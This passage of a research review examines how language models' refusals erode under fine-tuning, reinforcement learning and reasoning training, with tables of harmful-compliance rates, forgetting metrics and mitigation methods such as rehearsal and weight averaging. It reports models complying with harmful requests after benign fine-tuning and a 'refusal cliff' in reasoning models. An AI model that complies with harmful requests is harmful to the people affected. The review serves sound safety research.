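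Their argument treats the model as a compressor, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it briefly. They consider a model trained on a large dataset D₁ (pretraining), a much smaller one D₂ (safety training) and a still smaller disturbance D₃. As D₃ grows, the model gets worse at compressing the other two, at rates inversely proportional to their sizes:

|D₁| × change on D₁ ∝ |D₂| × change on D₂

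They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the disturbance would affect safety behaviour on the order of 10,000 times as much as behaviour learned in pretraining.

On this account, fine-tuning should damage refusals long before it damages general ability. Ji and colleagues also predict a rebound, in which models with more safety training revert faster. If that held for unrelated data, it would count heavily against the thin-reserve explanation, because a larger reserve would then be lost faster.

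One experiment tested whether models tend to return to earlier behaviour. It saved models at several points during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier ones'. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

To test for rebound, researchers trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers were safer before the unsafe training, but they lost that safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. The initial decline was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

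The later data in these experiments taught the opposite of the safety training, so the results are only limited evidence about the effect of training on arithmetic. A safer model gives unsafe answers a lower probability, so it has a higher loss on them and, by Prashant and colleagues' limit, can move further at each step. That would explain why the safer models fell faster at first, without any pull towards pretraining, but not why they finished lower. There is no comparable reason for a safer model to have a high loss on arithmetic.

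The theorem does not cover a customer's fine-tuning, because it describes a model trained on all three datasets together. Fine-tuning leaves out the first two, so neither contributes to the gradient. Taken literally, the spring law also implies that a larger safety dataset should make safety behaviour change less under a given disturbance, which is hard to reconcile with the rebound. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed a particular statistical distribution for the data and did not test across the whole course of pretraining and alignment. A general pull towards pretraining should also have weakened Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, but they remained intact after training on 1,600 arithmetic examples.

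## What happens to always-correct prompts during a single training run

Within-run drift is the claim that, during a training run, updates from other prompts make the model worse at prompts it has already mastered. If this applies to refusals, they could weaken before a customer fine-tunes the model. The closest tests of the claim use images, mathematics, logic puzzles and code, where a program can check every answer, so applying their results to refusals is an inference.

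### Images that networks never forgot

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, followed individual training images through whole runs. They used the standard classification loss, whose gradient fades on well-classified images much as DPO's does on well-ranked pairs. Each time an image came up, they recorded whether the network labelled it correctly, and they counted a forgetting event when the network mislabelled an image it had got right the time before.

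| Dataset | Images never forgotten once learned | Images removable without loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 91.7% | 80% |
| MNIST with the pixels scrambled | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 31.3% | 30% |

An image counted as never forgotten only if the network forgot it in none of five runs with different random seeds. For the last column, the researchers removed images, starting with the least forgotten, and trained new networks on the rest. On both sets of digits, accuracy began to fall before they had removed all the never-forgotten images, so some of those images were still useful.

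A second experiment tested drift more directly than removing images, which tests whether the remaining images can teach a new network the same thing. The researchers took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that a network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, then trained on the two sets in turn, for 20 passes each. While the network trained only on the forgettable images, its accuracy on the never-forgotten ones fell slightly. Its accuracy on the forgettable images fell much more while it trained only on the never-forgotten ones.

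A model can therefore retain satisfied examples without receiving any gradient from them, at least when the remaining data include harder examples of the same classes. The forgettable images tended to be unusual. When Toneva and colleagues mislabelled a random fifth of the images, none of the mislabelled images was among those never forgotten. Refusals about rare hazards may be similarly prone to forgetting.

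### A perfect score is partly luck

Reinforcement learning makes forgetting harder to measure, because a model that still occasionally fails a prompt can get a perfect score on a small sample of responses. If it fails the next time the prompt comes up, it may seem to have forgotten something even though its failure rate hasn't changed.

*MCPO* reports what looks like rapid forgetting. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, sampling 16 answers per prompt. One training step after the model had answered a prompt correctly all 16 times, they sampled new answers to it. Average accuracy on these mastered prompts had dropped to about 95%. Their share of each batch rose to about a quarter over the run, so such losses could affect much of the data.

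Luck could explain most of the drop. If the prompts' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, those that scored 16 out of 16 would have an average success rate of 17/18, or 94%, before any further training. In the actual run, success rates clustered near 0 and 1, which should make that average higher, so some of the drop may be real. A second set of answers from the unchanged model would have shown how much of the drop was due to luck.

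Continued forgetting at that pace would also be hard to reconcile with the rest of the run, in which the share of mastered prompts kept rising. With about 17,000 problems and batches of 128, training returns to a problem after roughly 133 steps. If the model lost 5% of its remaining accuracy on mastered prompts at every step, it would have almost none left by then.

### Reviewing mastered prompts early or late

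Qin and colleagues describe training as two opposing flows, in which some prompts become mastered while others stop being mastered. They call this correct-set turnover. If M_t is the set of mastered prompts at step t, then Δ steps later

retention = |M_t ∩ M_{t+Δ}| / |M_t|

and regression is 1 minus retention. Average accuracy hides regression whenever enough new prompts become mastered. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images as well as text, with GRPO. Its accuracy on validation problems, which they kept out of training, levelled off after about 100 steps. Meanwhile, the number of problems it had once solved but now got wrong kept rising. Part of that rise would happen without drift, since a problem with a steady 50% success rate counts as lost about half the time once the model has solved it.

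Of 1,275 logged reviews of mastered training prompts, 269 (21%) produced a mix of right and wrong answers. This is weak evidence of drift, because a prompt with a constant 97% success rate would produce such a mix in about 22% of groups of eight answers.

Their controlled comparison is stronger evidence. Starting from one checkpoint, they put a set of mastered prompts back into training either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They measured how many of the prompts the model still got right in all 16 attempts. With a 20-step delay, retention was lower than under immediate review for most of the waiting period, and it improved once the prompts returned. The longer the delay, the wider the gap was when the prompts returned.

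The growing gap favours drift as the explanation. Both versions of the experiment used the same prompts, so lucky scores at the start can't explain the gap. Immediate review could have created a gap by making the model better at these prompts while performance without it stayed level, but a single early boost would not obviously make the gap keep growing.

Qin and colleagues turned this into a training method, ReMind. When all eight answers to a prompt are correct, ReMind adds the prompt to a queue with probability 0.25. Every fifth step, it fills a tenth of the batch from the front of the queue, and the model writes new answers. A prompt that gets another perfect score leaves the queue. Otherwise, the mix of correct and incorrect answers gives GRPO a gradient, and the prompt goes to the back of the queue. Reviews make up about 2% of the training prompts and add about 3% to the running time.

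The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks that combine images and text. RL-ZVP reinforces uncertain tokens when every answer in a group is correct. The two random review methods use the same 2% budget as ReMind.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.88 |
| GRPO | 60.25 |
| *MCPO* | 61.30 |
| RL-ZVP | 61.89 |
| GRPO with review of random mastered prompts | 62.40 |
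| GRPO with review of random prompts seen earlier | 62.92 |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.06 |

Three further ReMind runs averaged 64.18, with a standard deviation of 0.03, but the GRPO score comes from a single run. The GRPO and ReMind models each solved about 500 validation problems at least once. By the end, the GRPO model got about 190 of these wrong, compared with 155 for the ReMind model.

It is less clear that protecting mastered prompts produced the gain. Reviewing random earlier prompts achieved 70% of it and did better than reviewing random mastered ones. Plain GRPO made only one pass through the 123,000 training problems, so repeating almost any prompt may have helped. When Qin and colleagues gave GRPO a second pass, its validation accuracy finished at 49.7%, below the 53.9% that ReMind reached in one pass, so the timing or choice of the repeated prompts matters too.

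### Which prompts slip

A breakdown by difficulty is more relevant to reliable refusals than the average scores. Qin and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each of 700 validation problems before and after training, and grouped the problems by the starting model's success rate.

| Starting success rate | Problems | Average before | After GRPO | After ReMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0%, up to 10% | 137 | 4.7% | 44.3% | 47.9% |
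| Above 30%, up to 50% | 55 | 40.3% | 69.9% | 76.3% |
| Above 90% | 87 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

On problems that the starting model solved more than 90% of the time, the average solve rate fell by 0.3 points under GRPO, which is small enough to be chance. ReMind therefore had almost nothing to repair in this group. On problems that the starting model solved at most 10% of the time, the average rose sharply, yet 24% of the problems ended with a lower solve rate than they started with under GRPO, and 17% did under ReMind. Some of these declines must be sampling noise, but the difference between the methods suggests that some were real.

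Prompts that the model masters during the run may be retained less securely than those it could solve from the start, but performance on them doesn't collapse. Qin and colleagues later retested prompts that had passed a ReMind review by step 200, using 16 answers each. The ReMind model fell short of a perfect score on 11.5% of them, and a GRPO model at the same step did so on 15.3%. A prompt with a steady 99% success rate would miss a perfect score 15% of the time.

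### Forgetting with the gradient restored

If mastered prompts drift only because they stop supplying a gradient, training on their correct answers should prevent the drift. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct test of this idea in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. They argue that the model's own progress also causes forgetting, because even with a fixed set of prompts, a changing model changes which groups are mixed and which answers training reinforces. They call the forgetting caused by this shift "endogenous forgetting".

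They compare each problem's current success rate, m_t, with its starting rate, m₀, and its best rate so far, m*. Averaged over problems,

attained gain = m* − m₀

unrecovered loss = m* − m_t

and the gain minus the loss is the net improvement. In one run on mathematics, Qwen3-8B had an attained gain of 28.2 points and an unrecovered loss of 17.5. Its accuracy therefore rose by only 10.7 points, from 23.7% to 34.4%.

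These figures can overstate forgetting, because a problem's best score is partly luck. A problem with a steady 50% success rate, tested with 160 answers at each of ten checkpoints, would show an apparent loss of about 6 points. Shen and colleagues therefore also made a more cautious estimate by choosing the best checkpoint with half the answers and scoring it with the other half. Comparing the losses from two runs is also safer than relying on the loss from one, since luck inflates both.

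For their main comparison, they collected the correct answers that had earned a positive advantage during GRPO and trained fresh copies of the starting model on them, using one pass of supervised fine-tuning. One copy received the answers in the order reinforcement learning had produced them, and the other received them shuffled. A correct answer earns a positive advantage only when its group also contains incorrect answers, so this data excluded every answer from an all-correct group. They then repeated the experiment with those answers included. The table shows unrecovered loss in percentage points.

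| Task and model | Mixed groups only, ordered | Mixed groups only, shuffled | All-correct groups included, ordered | All-correct groups included, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 7.3 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 5.0 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 2.7 |
| Coding, Llama-3.2-3B | 12.4 | 4.3 | 12.5 | 4.1 |
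| Coding, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 2.8 |

The ordered runs forgot more in all six settings. Their accuracy also peaked higher, but ended lower in four of the six. Shuffling mixes early and late answers throughout the run, so the model keeps training on what it learned at the start. In the ordered run that Shen and colleagues examined most closely, the loss on earlier answers stopped falling and then rose slowly.

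When training included the all-correct groups, the ordered runs still forgot more than the shuffled ones, by about as much as before. The answers in those groups came from a model that had just solved the problem on every attempt, so training on them should help a model that has started to fail. The lack of a gradient on mastered prompts therefore can't be the only cause of forgetting.

The three coding rows add little support for this conclusion. For Qwen3-1.7B, every reported measure is identical in the two experiments, and the other coding results are nearly identical. Separate runs on different data would rarely agree so closely. The puzzle and mathematics results differ enough to count as separate tests, and they support the same conclusion. But they measure forgetting over all the evaluation problems, so they don't show how much a gradient helps the mastered ones in particular.

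### What rehearsal repaired

Shen and colleagues then added rehearsal to GRPO. Alongside the usual update, each step also trains the model on some correct answers saved from earlier in the run. Unrecovered loss fell in seven of eight settings. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, it fell from 17.5 points to 4.5. The model also learned less at its peak, with attained gain falling from 28.2 points to 22.1, but forgetting fell by more, so final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%.

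The rehearsal mostly concerned prompts that the model had not mastered. The program chooses a stored prompt with a probability proportional to

(1 − p) × c

where p is the success rate in the prompt's latest group, and c is a factor that drops to zero after each rehearsal and slowly recovers. A prompt whose latest group was all correct has p = 1 and so normally gets no rehearsal at all. Protecting fragile successes may indirectly protect mastered prompts, but it seems likelier that most of the forgetting was on problems the model had never solved reliably. In ordinary GRPO runs with Qwen2.5-3B, the largest losses in mathematics and coding were on problems with starting success rates of 10% to 25%. In the logic puzzles, they were on problems that the model could not solve at the start.

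In the eighth setting, GRPO forgot little because it had stopped learning. The task was to replace the letters in an addition problem with digits. GRPO ended with 31.8% accuracy whether Qwen2.5-3B had one attempt or 64, so the model solved each puzzle either nearly every time or never. As the model lost earlier solutions, every answer in its groups became wrong and the training signal disappeared. Accuracy reached 58.6% with rehearsal, which doesn't depend on the model still being able to produce a correct answer. Rehearsal might likewise bring back a refusal that no longer appears in any sampled answer.

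The pattern of forgetting on training prompts fits the idea of a restoring signal. Shen and colleagues found substantial forgetting on mathematics prompts but only a little on coding prompts. The coding set had 320 questions, so with batches of 64, each question came up about every five steps. The mathematics set had 53,000 problems, so at the same batch size a full pass took more than 800 steps. The two tasks differ in other ways, but revisiting prompts more often gives training many more chances to correct new errors.

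### Giving mastered prompts a signal of their own

RL-ZVP is one of three methods that try to stabilise behaviour without replaying old answers. It scored 1.6 points higher than GRPO in Qin and colleagues' comparison. But it supplies a gradient for groups of answers that are all wrong as well as for groups that are all correct, so we can't tell from the score which change helped.

The method in *MCPO* acts on mastered prompts more specifically. For each token in an answer to a mastered prompt, let d be the change in its log-probability since the last update. The penalty is zero while d stays between −0.01 and 0.01. Outside that range it is

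e^d − d − 1

minus the same expression's value at the nearer limit, so it starts from zero and grows. Like a hinge loss, it tolerates small changes and resists large ones. But it compares only neighbouring versions of the model, so many small changes in the same direction could still add up.

The researchers tested this penalty separately from the method's other change, which gives more weight to prompts that the model usually gets right. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B scored 40.0% with DAPO, 40.4% with the new weighting alone and 44.2% with the penalty alone. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so the penalty's gain over DAPO amounts to 1.25 problems. The penalty also helped on two other benchmarks. It did not entirely stop the one-step drop on mastered prompts, as one would expect if part of that drop is luck.

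Shen and colleagues tested a historical baseline on coding, which compares each answer's reward with the prompt's last 64 or 128 rewards. Accuracy was higher than with GRPO, but the model still forgot substantially more than it did with rehearsal. A record of past rewards can discourage a new mistake, but it doesn't contain the earlier correct answer. With groups of eight, it also takes eight visits to a prompt to collect 64 rewards, and a prompt in a large dataset may never come up that often.

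### Training without the easy problems

Returning often to the same training prompts doesn't guarantee that the model keeps related abilities. In *RLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Math with DAPO for up to 45 passes through the data and compared which validation problems the model could solve at different checkpoints. Forgetting rates between an earlier and a later checkpoint were often above 10% and reached 35%, though the validation set, AIME 2024, is small enough that a few problems can change these rates a lot. Reward on the training problems kept rising long after validation accuracy had stopped improving, so repeated training seems to have preserved performance on the training prompts better than the wider ability.

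The RLoop method runs reinforcement learning for 200 steps and saves correct answers to problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time. It then restores the weights from before those steps, fine-tunes the model on the saved answers and starts again. This greatly reduced forgetting from one round to the next, but forgetting within each round remained about as common as in ordinary training. Because the saved answers exclude problems that the model usually solves, the improvement more plausibly comes from restoring the earlier weights, which undoes the round's drift, than from rehearsing mastered prompts.

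Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained Qwen2.5-3B only on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. After 512 steps, the model could solve 94.5% of a standard set of test problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 94.3% before training. When they extended the run to 2,048 steps, average accuracy declined as the model gradually forgot easier problems, though it continued to make progress on problems that the starting model could not solve. Similarly, a small image classifier's loss on common classes rose steadily as it trained mostly on rare ones.

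This result reflects erosion from leaving easy problems out of the data more than from saturation. Because those problems were absent, no objective could have directly restored performance on them. Difficulty filters create the same situation when they remove prompts that the model already handles well. Toneva and colleagues' never-forgotten images held up much better when they were left out of training, perhaps because the remaining images came from the same ten classes. Hard mathematics problems may not exercise all the habits that easy ones need.

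### What may carry over to refusals

Refusals could be less fragile than solutions to mathematics problems. If a solution needs 50 correct steps, lowering the reliability of each step from 99.9% to 99.8% lowers the solution's success rate from 95% to 90%. The same change would lower the success rate of a refusal that depends on one early decision from 99.9% to 99.8%. Many refusals are also well established before reinforcement learning begins, much like the problems that Qwen3-VL-8B already solved more than 90% of the time.

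But mathematics problems largely reward compatible skills, whereas helpfulness training rewards the model for answering, which can conflict with refusing. Other results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such a conflict would matter. They compared trained models with linear approximations based on the starting weights. The KL divergence between the two was at most 0.125 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, compared with more than 12 for two trained by supervised fine-tuning. If reinforcement learning stays this close to linear, a refusal's margin should fall roughly in proportion to how far the weights move, over the whole run, in the direction that lowers it.

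The Safe RLHF-V run shows that this conflict doesn't always reduce safety, at least on average. Recently learned refusals on subjects with few similar examples in the data are the most like the prompts that models began to get wrong in these experiments.

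## How much safety later fine-tuning removes

A company can accidentally weaken a safety-trained model's refusals by fine-tuning the model on harmless data. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was the first well-known demonstration. The researchers started with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, which both had extensive safety training, and trained them for one pass on popular public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows how many answers got the worst score.

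| Model | Later data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Every combination lost some, but not all, of its safety. Training on Alpaca for more passes did not necessarily make the models more harmful. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their safety training, or that data full of helpful answers might be teaching them to comply. Their experiment could not separate these two causes.

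Later results vary much more. *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that harmful compliance rose from near 0% to as high as 85.7% after training on only 100 harmless examples. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10% in a comparable test. At the other extreme, Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B kept its refusals after training on 1,600 arithmetic problems. Yet *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in the same model after LoRA training on problems from the same dataset. The loss therefore can't be predicted from the model and dataset alone.

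### Training settings

Some of the variation comes from how people run the fine-tuning. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with different learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data. They also tried averaging the model's weights over the course of training. The table gives harmful compliance on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests.

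| Later data | Ordinary settings | Best settings | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.70% |
| Alpaca | 18.46% | 8.08% | 3.08% |

Lower learning rates and larger batches generally preserved more safety. The researchers trained for more passes to make up for slower learning, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, stayed roughly level. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the MT-Bench score out of 10 was 4.46 with ordinary settings, 4.89 with the best settings and 4.33 with averaging.

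Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping the weights close to their starting values. Models whose weights had moved further tended to comply with harmful requests more often. When the researchers added random noise to the original weights, refusals disappeared while general helpfulness was still declining slowly. This supports the idea that it takes a smaller change in the weights to remove refusals than to damage other abilities.

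It is less clear why averaging works. At each step, the method updates a running average of the weights:

new average = η × old average + (1 − η) × current weights

The 2.70% result used η = 0.25. With that value, the original model's share of the average falls below one in a million after ten steps, so the formula as printed can't be what preserves the original weights.

The count of harmful answers may also be inaccurate, because it treats an answer as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) warns that keyword matching can miss refusals by fine-tuned models, depending on their style, so the 16% figure may include refusals in unfamiliar wording. A judge model ranked the three Dolly versions in the same order, with average harm scores of 1.59, 1.34 and 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the improvement is probably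 real even if its size is uncertain.

Better settings helped other models too. After training on Dolly, Qwen2.5-3B complied with 63% of the AdvBench requests under ordinary settings, 13% under the best settings and 3% with averaging. Compliance fell less on WildJailbreak, where the prompts disguise their harmful purpose, from 83% under ordinary settings to 67% under the best settings and 71% with averaging. The best settings also lowered Qwen's score on harmless prompts from 89% to 80%, so some of the extra safety may have been general caution. Averaging left that score almost unchanged.

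Careful settings don't fully prevent the loss of safety. Qi and colleagues measured the safety losses in the first table using the officially recommended learning rate and batch size for Llama-2. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made those losses worse.

### Which harmless data do damage

Llama-2-7B-Chat lost very different amounts of safety when fine-tuned on different datasets with the same ordinary settings. Kim and colleagues also trained it on ORCA, in which GPT-4 answers questions with detailed explanations. Harmful compliance was 0% after 15,000 ORCA examples and 0.19% after 50,000, compared with 15.96% after 14,400 examples from Dolly. This counts against the idea that leaving out safety examples is enough to weaken refusals, unless ORCA happens to include refusals, in which case the training would still have rehearsed them.

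Of the datasets, ORCA also most resembled a public set of safety examples, by a measure that compares the model's internal representations of two datasets. Kim and colleagues considered whether this resemblance protected the model, but all the similarity scores were very low (0.013 for ORCA and 0.002 for Dolly), and they doubted that similarity alone could explain the result.

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that safety lasts longer when the safety data are unlike the later fine-tuning data. Their design is stronger because they controlled the safety training. They taught Llama-2 base models, which had no safety training, to follow instructions using 52,000 ordinary conversations. They added harmful requests to this data, each paired with a safe answer from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

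To choose the safety examples, they computed the model's internal representation of each one and compared it with the representations of the later data. They trained one model on the most similar examples, one on the least similar and one on a random selection. They then fine-tuned all three on the same data, either Alpaca or SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. The table gives harmful compliance rates for models trained on 5,000 safety examples. The rates before later fine-tuning are averages over the models built for four later datasets.

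| Model and later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 7B, after Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, after SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B, before | 16.7% | 11.3% | 10.3% |
| 13B, after Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B, after SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The paper's headline difference of up to 10.33 percentage points matches the last row. But the 13B models already differed by more than 6 points on average before later fine-tuning, so similarity may account for only about 4 points of the extra loss. The 7B models started level and ended 3 to 5 points apart.

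The least similar examples did better than the most similar ones in all eight comparisons, four of which used only 1,000 safety examples, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But random selection did worse than the most similar examples in three of the eight, which would be unexpected if similarity explained the results. Even if the effect is real, it is small compared with the overall losses of roughly 30 to 60 points.

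A 7B model trained without safety examples complied with 63.3% of harmful requests before training on Alpaca and 55.3% afterwards. A 7B model trained with all 7,774 safety examples went from 3.3% to 32.3%. Safety training therefore lowered harmful compliance by 60 points before the Alpaca training and by 23 points after it, so a little under 40% of its effect remained.

### Some kinds of safety go first

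An average loss can hide larger losses on particular subjects. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, both GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 lost more safety on malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other subjects, whichever harmless dataset they were fine-tuned on. The researchers suspected the cause was that the original safety data covered some subjects better than others, though the pretraining data could also be responsible.

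Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, looked for the same unevenness across social groups. They used three safety tasks: recognising toxic statements about 13 groups, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark. None of these tasks involved refusals. They paired each safety task with a general task, either school science or one of two sets of commonsense questions, and trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on each pair in both orders.

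Order mattered in all nine pairings. Safety tasks learned first lost an average of 17.9 points of accuracy during later training on a general task, compared with 3.8 points for general tasks learned before a safety task. For example, training on science second reduced accuracy on the stereotype questions from 98% to 55%, while training on the stereotype questions second reduced science accuracy by only one point.

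This comparison somewhat exaggerates how fragile safety is, because the safety tasks had more accuracy to lose. Training on yes-or-no commonsense questions lowered accuracy at recognising toxic statements from 91% to 53%, and training in the reverse order lowered commonsense accuracy from 61% to 52%. Guessing would score 50% on either task, so the model lost nearly all it had learned in both cases, even though the first drop was about four times as large.

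Ung and colleagues define biased forgetting as the loss for one group minus the overall loss:

biased forgetting = (accuracy before − accuracy after, for the group) − (accuracy before − accuracy after, overall)

The largest gap was 10.1 points, for statements about Muslims, on which accuracy fell by about 48 points compared with 38 overall. This group also lost the most accuracy after each of the other two general tasks. But the later runs continued from the best model trained on toxic statements, so a weakness in that model could explain why the same group lost the most each time. If refusals fade as unevenly, a customer who tests only the average could miss a large loss on one subject.

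### Training a model to reason

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers create them through supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, or both. This training can remove far more safety than fine-tuning on an ordinary instruction dataset does.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with s1.1-7B, a reasoning model that has the same architecture and had supervised training on worked solutions. On JailbreakBench, a set of mostly direct harmful requests, 97% of the Qwen model's answers were safe, compared with 28% of s1.1's. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the figures were 57% for Qwen and 49% for s1.1. The gap was larger on JailbreakBench, where the Qwen model was more reliable,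 so a high refusal rate before reasoning training gave little protection.

How much safety fine-tuning removes seems to depend heavily on the training method. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models before and after reasoning training. On average, supervised training raised harmful compliance by 24.8 points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2. The clearest comparison is between four models that share Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct as a starting point. The table shows their harmful compliance on 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails dataset.

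| Model | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% |
| After reinforcement learning on mathematics | 15.7% |
| After supervised reasoning training (OpenThinker) | 27.5% |
| After supervised reasoning training (s1.1) | 50.3% |

Reinforcement learning did much less damage to safety than supervised training, but it wasn't harmless. The average improvement came from a mathematics model that complied with 63% of these requests before reinforcement learning, so it had little safety to lose. All three models that started from safety-trained versions got slightly worse on BeaverTails, by 0.6 to 5.8 points.

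Cho and colleagues also give a proof that reinforcement learning can preserve safety. As with capped rewards, the best possible model under a KL penalty reweights the original model's answers, in this case by how likely each is to earn the reward. If safe and unsafe answers to a harmful request are equally likely to earn a mathematics reward, their relative probabilities don't change. But the proof assumes training can adjust the answers to each prompt separately. It therefore leaves out the interference that arises in a real model because mathematics problems and harmful requests share weights.

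The supervised models also learned from different data, so better mathematical theory would not settle how much of the difference comes from the method itself. One plausible explanation is that a model needs to change less to learn from its own answers than from another model's solutions. Nguyen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning stayed much closer to a linear approximation than supervised fine-tuning did, which fits this explanation.

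Some of the danger comes from reasoning itself, without any change in the weights. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3 models, which let users turn thinking on or off. They judged the written reasoning and the final answers separately, and the table covers only the final answers.

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
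|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

Forgetting can't explain these increases, since both columns show results from the same weights. But the increases are much smaller than the gaps between s1.1 and the models it resembles, so thinking is unlikely to explain most of those gaps.

### Whether reasoning models still detect harm

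A reasoning model that helps with a bank robbery may have failed to detect that the request was harmful, or detected it and helped anyway. To find out which, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a probe to distinguish the internal states behind refusals from those behind ordinary answers, then applied it at every token of a model's reasoning. The probe outputs a refusal score, which is its estimate of the probability that the model will refuse.

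In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off near the values for safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, where the model closes its reasoning and begins the answer. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and the thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no cliff. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, the cliff shrank and the model refused more often.

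The probe may detect harm more than any intention to refuse. Its refusal examples all came from harmful requests and its other examples from ordinary conversations, so it could have scored well in training by responding only to harmful subject matter. This hardly affects the question of detection, because a high score still means that the model's internal state distinguishes harmful requests from ordinary ones. Yin and colleagues also found a cause for the drop. Switching off about 3% of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, brought harmful compliance below 10%. The models therefore had enough information to refuse, but other parts of the computation overrode it.

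*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with an instruction. As released, the 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B versions of Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 68%, 53% and 38% of the requests in the HarmBench benchmark. They leaned heavily towards answering, refusing between 0.8% and 5.2% of harmless prompts. The researchers then began each harmful request with a sentence that called it harmful and told the model to refuse. With this instruction, the models produced enough safe reasoning to serve as new training data.

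Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the models retain hidden knowledge of safety. But the instruction reveals the answer, so it tests whether a model can explain a refusal more than whether it can recognise a harmful request. Yin and colleagues' probe is better evidence of recognition, and it agrees with Cao and colleagues' results on models fine-tuned on harmless data. Neither reasoning study compared the models with their earlier versions, so the reported rates show how unsafe the models are but not how much safety the reasoning training removed.

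### Losses between training stages

Safety can also fall while a developer is still training a model. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, released versions from several stages of training, and Latif and colleagues tested the 7B versions on two sets of harmful requests. One branch produces an ordinary assistant (Instruct) and the other a reasoning model (Think). Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

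| OLMo 3 7B version | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the safety in both the Instruct and Think branches, and DPO then raised the rate of unsafe answers in both. On SORRY-Bench, reinforcement learning lowered the rate again, leaving Instruct slightly less safe than after supervised fine-tuning and Think slightly safer. On AILuminate, the final Instruct model gave unsafe answers to twice as many requests as it had after supervised fine-tuning.

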